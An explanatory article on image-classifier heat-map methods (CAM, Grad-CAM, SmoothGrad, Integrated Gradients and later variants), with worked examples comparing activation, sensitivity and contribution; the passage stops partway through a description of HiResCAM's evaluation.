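# Do highly activated regions coincide with highly sensitive regions in CAM, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients?

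## What do "activated" and "sensitive" mean in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a number for each category, such as "dog" or "car". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which process the picture in a series of layers. It is hard to tell from the millions of numbers inside such a network why it produced a particular output, so people often use a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks some parts of the picture as more important to the output than others.

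Class activation mapping (CAM), Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are four of the best-known methods for drawing such maps. CAM and Grad-CAM take their spatial pattern mainly from activation, meaning how strongly the network's internal features respond at each place. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients start from sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the picture changed at that place. If the strongly activated places and the sensitive places differ, the four maps cannot all be correctly read as pictures of what mattered to the model.

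### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights, over its input. At every position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by those weights and adds the products, so the result is large where the local pattern fits the filter. The results for one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. A layer with many filters produces a stack of feature maps, one per "channel".

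Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a typical network of this kind. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. A rectified linear function replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Later layers repeat these steps, and after the fifth convolutional layer there are 256 feature maps of 6 by 6. Those 9,216 numbers go into fully connected layers, which have no spatial layout and produce a value for each class.

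Early layers in this network respond to corners and edges, while late layers respond to things as complex as dogs or keyboards. But a late feature map doesn't always respond to the labeled object. Zeiler and Fergus examined one fifth-layer map that responded to the grass in the background of several pictures whose foreground objects had little in common.

The class score is the network's output for one class before the softmax, the final step that turns all the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The distinction matters for heat maps because the probability of "dog" can rise either when the dog score goes up or when the scores of other classes go down. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the score to generate artificial images representing a class, and they also took their gradients from it. Other researchers use the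 probability, so two maps with the same name may be computed from slightly different outputs.

Software turns an internal grid into a heat map by enlarging the grid to the size of the picture and filling in the values between grid points. With a 6 by 6 grid and a 224 by 224 pixel picture, each cell covers a square about 37 pixels wide, so 36 values determine the colour of about 50,000 pixels. Much of the soft look of these maps comes from the enlargement. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that maps tracing the influence of training images on a prediction grow smoother at deeper layers, as expected when the underlying grids get smaller. The placement is also approximate, because each cell in a deep layer draws on an area of the picture larger than the square it colours.

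### Activation, sensitivity and contribution

An activation is the value of a feature map at one position, and a region is highly activated when these values are large there. A layer with 256 feature maps has 256 activations at every position, so defining a single activated region requires choosing one map or combining several. Activations are also not specific to a class. For a picture of a dog with a ball, the network computes the same activations whether the user asks about "dog" or "tennis ball". CAM and Grad-CAM bring in the class only through the weights they use to add the feature maps together.

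Sensitivity is how much the class score changes when an input pixel or an internal activation changes. Simonyan and colleagues introduce it with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight is then a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, which together form the gradient. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of each pixel's derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels.

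Contribution is the share of the class score, or of its difference from the score of a reference input, that a method assigns to a pixel or position. In the linear classifier, it is the weight times the pixel's value. A pixel with a very large weight and a value of zero contributes nothing to the weighted sum, although the score is very sensitive to it. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue similarly in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a text model can be sensitive to an input, but whether that input was important for the prediction depends on its actual value.

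Terminology varies between papers. Bastings and Filippova use "saliency" for contribution, while Simonyan and colleagues use it for the size of the gradient. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, use "attribution" for what this text calls "contribution". They also suggest checking the units to tell sensitivity from contribution, since sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output.

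### A worked example

Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with the function Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point (0, 0). The derivative with respect to X1 is cos(0) = 1 and the derivative with respect to X2 is −sin(0) = 0, so the output there is sensitive only to X1. But the sine term is 0 and the cosine term is 1, so X2 contributes the whole output. The two measures therefore rank the inputs in opposite order, even though the function has no hidden layers.

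A little more arithmetic on the same function shows how much hangs on the exact definitions.

| Quantity at (0, 0) | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the input's own term | 0 | 1 |
| Change in Y when the input rises by π | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, π/2) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (−π/2, 0) | 1 | 0 |

A large change reverses the gradient's ranking of the inputs. Raising X1 by π brings the sine back to zero, while raising X2 by π takes the cosine from 1 to −1. Measurements with large and tiny steps can therefore rank the inputs differently, even though both can reasonably be called "sensitivity".

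The rows for Integrated Gradients use a baseline, the reference input from which this method measures contributions. The function here is a sum of separate terms, so each input's share can be read directly from its term. A neural network can't be separated this way, so Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the output and the output at the baseline among the inputs. Mamalakis and colleagues describe the baseline as a point where the output is zero, but both (0, π/2) and (−π/2, 0) meet that condition and lead to opposite answers. If (0, 0) itself were the baseline, there would be no difference to divide, and both inputs would get zero.

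Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, found the same dependence in a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a copy for digits with values from −1 to 0 and adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. For corresponding pictures, the two networks had identical activations, outputs and gradient maps. But the gradient times the input gave different maps for the two networks, and so did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. The Integrated Gradients maps matched when the baseline was a black image, whose values shift with the pixel range. Changing the pixel range therefore left activation and sensitivity the same, but it changed the measured contribution unless the method used a suitable baseline.

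### Which sensitivity?

Sensitivity can be measured by differentiating the class score with respect to either the pixels or the activations of an internal layer, and the chain rule connects the two. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) computes how the class output changes with each hidden unit at each position, and how that unit changes with each pixel. The product of these derivatives is the sensitivity to the pixel through that unit, and multiplying it by the pixel's value gives a contribution. Internal sensitivity is easier to compare with the activations because both lie on the same grid, so neither map has to be enlarged. Comparing the activations with a pixel-level sensitivity map mixes any real disagreement with the difference in resolution.

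Sensitivity also depends on the size of the change to the input. The gradient describes infinitesimal changes. For large ones, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A map like this, called an occlusion map, shows how the class score or probability changes when a mask covers one patch at a time, and the result depends on the size of the mask. Bastings and Filippova class this procedure as a measure of contribution because it compares the output with and without the input, and the distinction between sensitivity and contribution does become less clear for large changes. They also raise the known objection that a picture with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can drop because the picture is strange rather than because important evidence is missing.

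Zeiler and Fergus used their occlusion maps for what may be the most direct early test of overlap. For each of three pictures, they found the fifth-layer feature map with the strongest response and compared what it responded to with the places where the grey square most reduced the probability of the correct class. The two regions coincided in a picture of a Pomeranian, where the strongest map responded to the dog's face and covering the face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply. They differed in a picture of a car, where the strongest map responded to text on the car but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. They also differed in a picture containing several objects, where the strongest map responded to human faces but the output depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses multiple feature maps, so the one with the strongest response need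 not be the one that matters most for the class.

Three pictures prove only that activated and sensitive regions can differ. The test also used a single feature map, whereas CAM uses a weighted sum of all of them, and the test tracked probability instead of the class score. When the square hid the Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". We cannot tell from the probability alone how much of this change came from a lower dog score and how much from a higher ball score.

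Finally, a change at some place in the image can raise or lower the class score, and a map of absolute values hides the sign of that effect. Mamalakis and colleagues built a test in which the sign matters a great deal. Their network decides whether square or circular frames cover more area. In one picture the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle 180, so the square pixels support the correct answer and the circle pixels count against it. Without the signs, all the frames look like evidence for the same answer.

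The choice between signed and absolute values can also change a measured correlation. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared gradients with contribution methods such as gradient times input. The correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.02 with signs kept, but reached 0.35 on absolute values. The network forecasts a chaotic system with three variables, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in image classifiers, but they are a reason to check whether any reported agreement was measured with signs kept.

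### Where the four methods belong

Kindermans and colleagues sort the methods that explain single predictions into gradient, signal and attribution methods. Gradient methods measure sensitivity, which is how a small change to the input affects the score. Signal methods try to isolate the input patterns that stimulate neurons in higher layers. One example is DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus used to project activations back into pixels. Attribution methods divide the output into contributions from the individual inputs. These contributions must add up approximately to the output, a requirement called completeness that doesn't apply to gradient maps.

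Integrated Gradients is an attribution method under this division. SmoothGrad is harder to classify because it is used with another method. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, applies the other method to each copy and averages the results. It is usually used with plain gradients, which produces a sensitivity map, and Mamalakis and colleagues classify it as a sensitivity method. With an attribution method, it would average contributions.

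CAM, Grad-CAM and their descendants all weight feature maps, as *Region-CAM* (2025) describes. The "Grad" in Grad-CAM is a little misleading, because the method averages gradients over all positions to get one weight per feature map. The gradients therefore decide how much each map counts, while the activations decide where the heat map lights up. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are often listed alongside these two, but they are not class activation mapping methods because they don't add up feature maps to make their pictures. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction between gradient saliency and activation maps, and cautions that neither local sensitivity nor internal activation is sufficient evidence for the output.

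The question of overlap arises when we compare methods across this line, and it changes with the methods we compare. Comparing CAM with SmoothGrad tests activation against sensitivity, while comparing CAM with Integrated Gradients tests activation against contribution. A mismatch in the second comparison could come from the choice of baseline as easily as from anything in the network.

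## What do CAM, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients compute?

All four methods take a trained network, an image and a class, and return a grid of numbers that is shown as a heatmap. CAM and Grad-CAM work on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, so their grids are coarse. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work on the pixels. Let S be the class score, Aₖ(p) the activation of feature map k at position p, and xᵢ the value of pixel i.

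### CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed CAM for networks with a very simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each feature map to a single number, its mean over all positions. The class score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with one learned weight wₖ for each feature map and class. Since this is a sum over feature maps of sums over positions, the order of the two sums can be swapped. Adding over the feature maps first gives one value for each position:

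M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

This grid is the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of a mean, which only rescales the map, and they leave out the constant term, so the map's values add up exactly to the class score.

For example, a network might have two 2 by 2 feature maps, one that responds to fur and one that responds to round shapes. The weights on these maps are 1 and −0.5 for "dog", and −0.5 and 2 for "tennis ball".

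| Position | Fur map | Round-shape map | CAM for "dog" | CAM for "tennis ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Sum (class score) | | | 2 | 6 |

The activations are the same for both classes, and only the weights differ. Zhou and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

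CAM's weights also measure sensitivity. Raising any activation in the fur map by one unit raises the dog score by 1, so the map's weight is the derivative of the score with respect to that activation. This derivative is the same at every position in the map, so the differences between positions come from the activations.

Most networks of the time didn't end this way. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from three well-known networks, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters followed by pooling, and fine-tuned the modified networks on 1.3 million images. In most cases classification performance fell by 1 to 2%. They also removed some of the later layers to get a finer grid, 14 by 14 in two of the networks and 13 by 13 in the third. A CAM heat map made this way explains the modified network, not the original.

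### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the learned weights with gradients, which exist for any network whose output is differentiable. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and store the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Work backwards from the class score to get its derivative with respect to every activation in that layer.
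3. Average the derivatives over the Z positions of each feature map, which gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero: M(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p)).

Software then enlarges the grid, which is 14 by 14 for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used. If a network ends with the layers CAM requires, Grad-CAM's weights are the same as CAM's apart from a constant factor.

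The third step discards how the derivative varies across a feature map. If the derivative is +1 over half of the map and −1 over the other half, the average is zero and the map contributes nothing to the heatmap, however strong its activations are and however much the score depends on them locally. A later method, HiResCAM, instead multiplies activations and gradients position by position. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a partial linearization of the rest of the network, meaning that it approximates the later layers as linear around the current activations.

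The fourth step removes negative totals, which count as evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that places with negative totals probably belong to other categories. When they left the negative values in, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the requested class and located objects less accurately. Without the negative values, however, the map no longer adds up to the score. In the invented example, the dog map would keep its 4 and lose both values of −1, so it would sum to 4 although the dog score is 2.

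Grad-CAM is also used outside convolutional networks, including on vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes the usual adaptation, which takes the token activations from a normalization layer at the end of the network and arranges them in a grid. The resulting map should be read with some extra caution, because a late token may hold information from far outside its own patch. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, point out that convolution is local by design, whereas attention in a transformer carries information over long distances.

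### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad starts from the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Maps of this gradient tend to have bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate sharply over very small distances. They moved gradually between two pictures that a person could not tell apart. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. The gradient at one picture may therefore be a poor guide to nearly identical pictures.

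Their remedy is to average the gradient over a neighbourhood:

M(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x + εⱼ

Here n is the number of noisy copies, and each εⱼ is a fresh set of random values, one per pixel, from a normal distribution with mean zero. For the Inception v3 network, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps.

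Smilkov and colleagues take absolute values for photographs because the gradient is positive for a white ball on a dark background but negative for a dark ball on a bright one. They also cap the largest values at about the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. The formula averages signed derivatives, so a pixel whose derivative keeps switching sign between copies ends up near zero, whereas taking absolute values before averaging would keep it bright.

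SmoothGrad measures the slope of a blurred version of the class score, so it reflects input changes of roughly the size of the noise instead of infinitesimal ones. Activations affect it only indirectly, by determining which rectified linear units are on and therefore which paths the gradient can follow.

It's less clear that the smoother map is more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case averaging would hide their importance. They had no ground truth to test against and compared the maps by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images.

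### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a path to a reference picture instead of in a cloud around the original. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the contribution of pixel i, for a network output F and a baseline b, as

Cᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the straight path from b to x

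The average is an integral over t from 0 to 1, with the gradient evaluated at b + t(x − b). If the baseline is an all-zero black image, the path is the picture fading in from black to full brightness. The user approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points along the path, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value from the baseline to the picture. Between 20 and 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral. For a colour picture, the method then combines the three channel values at each pixel.

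In Integrated Gradients, the average gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input's difference from the baseline gives a contribution. As in SmoothGrad, the formula contains no internal activations.

For Integrated Gradients, completeness means that the contributions sum to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline. This holds because, over each tiny step along the path, the output changes by the sum of each pixel's change times its derivative. Adding up all the steps gives the full change in the output, and Integrated Gradients keeps a separate total for each pixel. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that completeness generally fails when a method gives some parts of the path more weight than others.

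Sundararajan and colleagues define F as an output between 0 and 1, so the contributions add up to a change in probability. If F is the class score instead, the contributions add up to a change in the score. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the contributions account for nearly the whole output. They also advise users to check that the contributions add up to the change in output, and to use more points to approximate the integral if they don't.

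Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output from the baseline, but it doesn't determine how much each input receives. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. The output rises from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients assigns the entire change to the first input because it is always the smaller one along the straight path. A different method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, assigns half to each input. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them seems somewhat subjective.

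The factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) plays the same role as the pixel value in the linear classifier. If a pixel has the same colour as the baseline, this factor is zero, so the pixel's contribution is zero however sensitive the output is to it. Smilkov and colleagues describe this problem for methods that multiply by the pixel value. If black is zero, these methods never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball. With a white baseline, the ball can be highlighted but the background can't. A plain gradient map doesn't have this limitation, so part of any disagreement between the two maps may be due to the colours of the picture.

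Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black baseline because it represents the absence of an object, but they accept that an image of pure noise would also work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sorts the successors of Integrated Gradients by whether they change the baseline, the path or both. For example, Expected Gradients averages over many baselines drawn from the data, and Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the image. Both methods still satisfy completeness.

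### When the gradient vanishes

Integrated Gradients was a response to saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect on the output and small changes to it no longer matter. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one rectified linear unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The rectified linear (ReLU) term is 1 − x below x = 1 and zero above it, so the function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because the curve is flat there, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

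The slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the input x = 2, so its result is the share of copies that fall below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that threshold is two standard deviations below the input, so the share is about 2.3%. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

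| Method at x = 2 | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | standard deviation 0.4 | 0.006 |
| SmoothGrad | standard deviation 0.5 | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad | standard deviation 1 | 0.159 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline 1.5 | 0 |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have different units here, so 0.023 and 1 are not directly comparable. Multiplying the SmoothGrad value by the distance of 2 gives it the same units as Integrated Gradients, but the result is only 0.046. If x ranges from 0 to 2, noise of 10 to 20% means a standard deviation of at most 0.4, which makes the SmoothGrad value even smaller. The SmoothGrad figures in the table are averages over infinitely many noisy copies. With 50 copies and a standard deviation of 0.5, about one run in three would have no copy below 1 and would return exactly zero.

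So SmoothGrad's averaging helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to sample inputs where the function still slopes. Integrated Gradients covers the slope by following a path from the input to the baseline, but it fails if the baseline is also in the flat region. With a baseline of 1.5, for example, the output at the baseline is already 1, the same as at the input, so the contribution is zero.

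The activation also fails to reveal the input's effect in this network. If we treat the unit ReLU(1 − x) as a feature map with a single position, its activation at x = 2 is 0, although the derivative of the output with respect to that activation is −1. Grad-CAM multiplies the two and gets zero. The input affects the output by switching the unit off, and a heat map of the current picture's activations is blank where a unit is off.

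### Hybrids

Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a map from Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values at each rectified linear unit during the backward pass. For the class "tiger cat", Grad-CAM locates the cat and the Guided Backpropagation map adds details such as the stripes. The product is bright only where both maps are bright, so it can't show where they disagree. A region that is highly activated but insensitive looks as dark as one that is neither highly activated nor sensitive.

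*Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) addresses saturation by following the path from a black image to the picture. At each point on the path, it weights the feature maps by gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but applies the weights to the change in activation from the baseline. It then sets negative totals to zero and averages the maps. In the one-unit network above, this gives 0.75 where Grad-CAM gives 0, because the switched-off unit had an activation of 1 at the baseline. The result is not 1, though, so the method lacks Integrated Gradients' guarantee that attributions sum to the change in output.

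The difference was small on photographs. Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested two networks on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with 20 kinds of object. One measure was the average percentage drop in the network's confidence when its input is limited to the 15% of pixels with the highest heat map values. A smaller drop is better.

| Measure | Network | Grad-CAM | Integrated Grad-CAM |
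|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in confidence | VGG-16 | 49.47% | 47.96% |
| Drop in confidence | ResNet-50 | 35.80% | 34.49% |
| Share of heat inside the object | VGG-16 | 55.44% | 55.94% |
| Share of heat inside the object | ResNet-50 | 60.08% | 60.41% |

Computing a map with 20 points on the path took 54.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM. Saturation may be a smaller problem at the last convolutional layer than the toy function suggests, or these measures may be too coarse to detect it, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

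Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, object that Integrated Grad-CAM underestimates contributions that resemble its baseline, which is the same black-ball problem. Their method draws baselines from a reference dataset, takes random points between the picture and those baselines, adds smoothing noise and averages the resulting gradient terms into one weight per feature map. This combines Expected Gradients with the idea behind SmoothGrad. The method changes only the gradient computation, so the spatial pattern still comes from the activations of the original picture. In their own evaluation with 19 quality measures, they report better results than earlier CAM methods.

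### What recent CAM variants change

The review by Eshghi and colleagues covers 57 papers on CAM and related methods. Many variants keep the weighted sum of feature maps and differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Score-CAM masks the picture with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as the weight, while Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero and records how far the score falls. Both replace the gradient with the effect of a large change, so they can give weight to a feature whose gradient has vanished. However, they need one run of the network per feature map, which typically takes hundreds of times as much computation as the gradient-based versions, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025).

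LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by the positive gradient there, instead of using one average gradient for the whole map. Sensitivity therefore helps determine which regions the heat map highlights, so not every CAM variant is simply an activation map.

Finer-CAM (2025) instead explains why one class scores higher than a similar class. According to *Diffusion-CAM* (2026), this emphasises the details that distinguish the two. In CAM's terms, each feature map is weighted by the difference between its weights for the two classes. If a fur detector supports "husky" and "wolf" equally, it contributes nothing to the final map, even though it is strongly activated and both scores depend on it.

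Other recent variants add second derivatives, which describe how quickly the gradient changes. Cai treats the positions on the grid as players in a cooperative game and uses the Shapley value, which is each player's average effect on the result over all orders in which the players could join. If the score is approximated by its gradient alone, this value is the activation times the gradient at that position, summed over the feature maps. Cai's ShapleyCAM also includes a second-order term. In tests on 12 networks with six measures, Cai found that this term typically made the explanations more accurate.

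*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) introduced ADAPT-CAM, which also uses curvature. ADAPT-CAM squares the gradients before adding them up, so that positive and negative values don't cancel as they can in Grad-CAM. It then reduces the weight of feature maps whose gradients change quickly, on the grounds that such gradients are a less stable guide to how the score responds. The weights also depend on positive gradients and local contrast, and the method sets its parameters separately for each picture. The final map is still a weighted sum of the original feature maps, lightly blurred.

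Sahar and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet pictures. With a ResNet-50 network, confidence dropped by an average of 19.1% for ADAPT-CAM and 54.1% for Grad-CAM, a far larger gap than Integrated Grad-CAM achieved in its own tests. But on a second measure, of how quickly confidence recovers as the highlighted pixels return to an empty picture, ADAPT-CAM scored 0.530 and Grad-CAM 0.508, with standard errors of about 0.012. A map that covers more of the picture leaves more of it visible to the network, which alone could shrink the drop. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, also cites earlier work showing that methods can easily obtain artificially high results on both kinds of measure.

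Using curvature also doesn't solve saturation. In the one-unit network at x = 2, the first and second derivatives are both zero. More generally, if a network contains only convolutions, fully connected layers, rectified linear units and max pooling, its class score is piecewise linear and has zero curvature at almost every picture. The softmax adds curvature, and Sahar and colleagues differentiate the probability instead of the class score. Their weights may therefore partly reflect competition between classes rather than how the network computed the score for the class in question.

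## Must a strongly activated region also be one the output is sensitive to?

A strongly activated region need not be one the output is sensitive to. A feature can have a large value but no effect on the score, while a feature whose value is zero can have a strong effect if it rises. In one common type of network, the score's derivative is the same at every position within each of the last feature maps, so the score is no more sensitive to one region of a map than to another.

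### When the gradient is flat

The network that CAM requires ends with global average pooling and one final layer. With Z positions in each feature map and a constant b, its class score is

S = b + Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

Differentiating with respect to a single activation leaves one term:

∂S/∂Aₖ(p) = wₖ / Z

The position p does not appear on the right-hand side, so the spatial pattern of a CAM map comes only from the activations. In the invented dog and tennis ball network, the output is no more sensitive to the top left position, where the fur map is 4, than to the bottom left, where both maps are zero.

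Averaging identical derivatives changes nothing, so Grad-CAM's heat map here is the CAM map divided by Z, with the negative values removed. Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that their method, HiResCAM, also reduces to CAM in these networks. These include ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, so the choice between the three methods makes no difference at the last convolutional layer of many widely used classifiers.

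The flat gradient also makes the correlation between the two maps undefined at this layer. Correlation divides by the standard deviation of each map, and a flat map has a standard deviation of zero, so the result is 0/0. This should not be reported as a correlation of zero. Rank correlation is undefined too, because all positions tie in the gradient map.

Position still matters in such a network if the change is large. The score is linear in the last activations, so setting all the activations at position p to zero lowers the score by exactly (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p), which is the CAM value divided by Z. The regions that CAM highlights are therefore the ones whose removal would lower the score most, even though the same tiny change to this layer's activations would have the same effect at every position.

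The overlap can also depend on where the code takes the gradient. Many networks apply a rectified linear unit just before the pooling. The derivative with respect to the values after that unit is the same at every position, as above. The derivative with respect to the values before it is wₖ/Z where the unit is on and zero where it is off, so the sensitive positions in each feature map are exactly the ones with a positive activation. This partial overlap follows from the definition of the unit.

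The derivatives with respect to the pixels are not flat. By the chain rule, they are

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (wₖ/Z) Σₚ ∂Aₖ(p)/∂xᵢ

This formula contains the slopes of the activations, not their values. A detector with a value of 10 may barely change when the pixels change slightly, while one with a value of 0.1 may change sharply.

In a network that consists only of convolutions, rectified linear units and max pooling, with no bias terms, a large activation must be sensitive to at least some of the pixels it draws on. Scaling every pixel value by a positive factor scales every activation by the same factor, so by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, each activation equals the sum, over the pixels, of the pixel value times the activation's derivative with respect to that pixel. But a pixel affects the output score through many feature maps and positions, and these effects can cancel. Most trained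 networks also have bias terms, which further weaken the link between activation and sensitivity.

### When each position has its own weight

Older networks such as VGG-16 feed the last feature maps into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position. In a simple case with one 2 by 2 feature map, one fully connected layer and no bias term, the score is the sum of each activation times its weight, and each weight is the gradient of the score with respect to its activation.

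| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 (class score) |

The average gradient is 4/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by 1 and returns it unchanged. The map peaks at the top left, where the gradient is zero. Raising the activation there from 4 to 400 would make the peak a hundred times higher but leave the score at 1. The bottom right has the second-highest value in the Grad-CAM map, although its activation lowers the score by 2.

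Spearman's rank correlation between the activations and the absolute gradients summarises the mismatch. Ranked from the smallest and listed in table order, the activations have ranks 4, 2, 1 and 3, and the absolute gradients have ranks 1, 4, 3 and 2. The squared rank differences add up to 18, so the coefficient for four positions is 1 − 6 × 18 / (4 × 15) = −0.8. Keeping the signs of the gradients gives −0.6.

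These numbers come from a made-up example. If the weights were instead 4, 1, 0 and 2, the correlation would be +1. The architecture permits any correlation in between, so how well the two patterns match in a trained network has to be measured on real images.

The last column of the table shows contributions, so it isn't a sensitivity map either. The bottom left is the second most sensitive position, but its product is zero because its activation is zero.

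### HiResCAM

HiResCAM uses this product and adds it up over the feature maps:

M(p) = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aₖ(p)) Aₖ(p)

The formula itself was not new. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, discuss the same sum under the name "linear approximation" and trace it to work from 2016. Draelos and Carin add a proof that the map is exact for a particular type of network. Suppose the last feature maps go straight into one fully connected layer, with a weight wₖ(p) for each feature map and position:

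S = b + Σₚ Σₖ wₖ(p) Aₖ(p)

The derivative of the score S with respect to Aₖ(p) is wₖ(p), so HiResCAM's value at p is Σₖ wₖ(p) Aₖ(p), which is the amount position p adds to the score. The map's values sum to S − b. Grad-CAM replaces wₖ(p) with its average over all positions, so its values are no longer the amounts that each position adds to the score.

The proof holds only for the last convolutional layer of a network with one fully connected layer after it. If a second layer with rectified linear units is added, the result can fail. Take a score of ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 3), where A₁ and A₂ are the activations at two positions and both equal 2. The score is 1 and both derivatives are 1, so HiResCAM gives each position a 2, for a total of 4. Removing either activation lowers the score by only 1, because the ReLU then outputs 0. Draelos and Carin say they know of no gradient-based method with such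 a guarantee for every convolutional architecture. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing a network whose final layers make CAM or HiResCAM exact.

They measured how far Grad-CAM departs from the exact map on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They replaced the global average pooling in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with a new convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, then fine-tuned both networks on 7,087 images. Without this change, Grad-CAM and the exact method would have produced the same map. For each of the 1,449 validation images, they computed the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) between the Grad-CAM heat map and the exact one.

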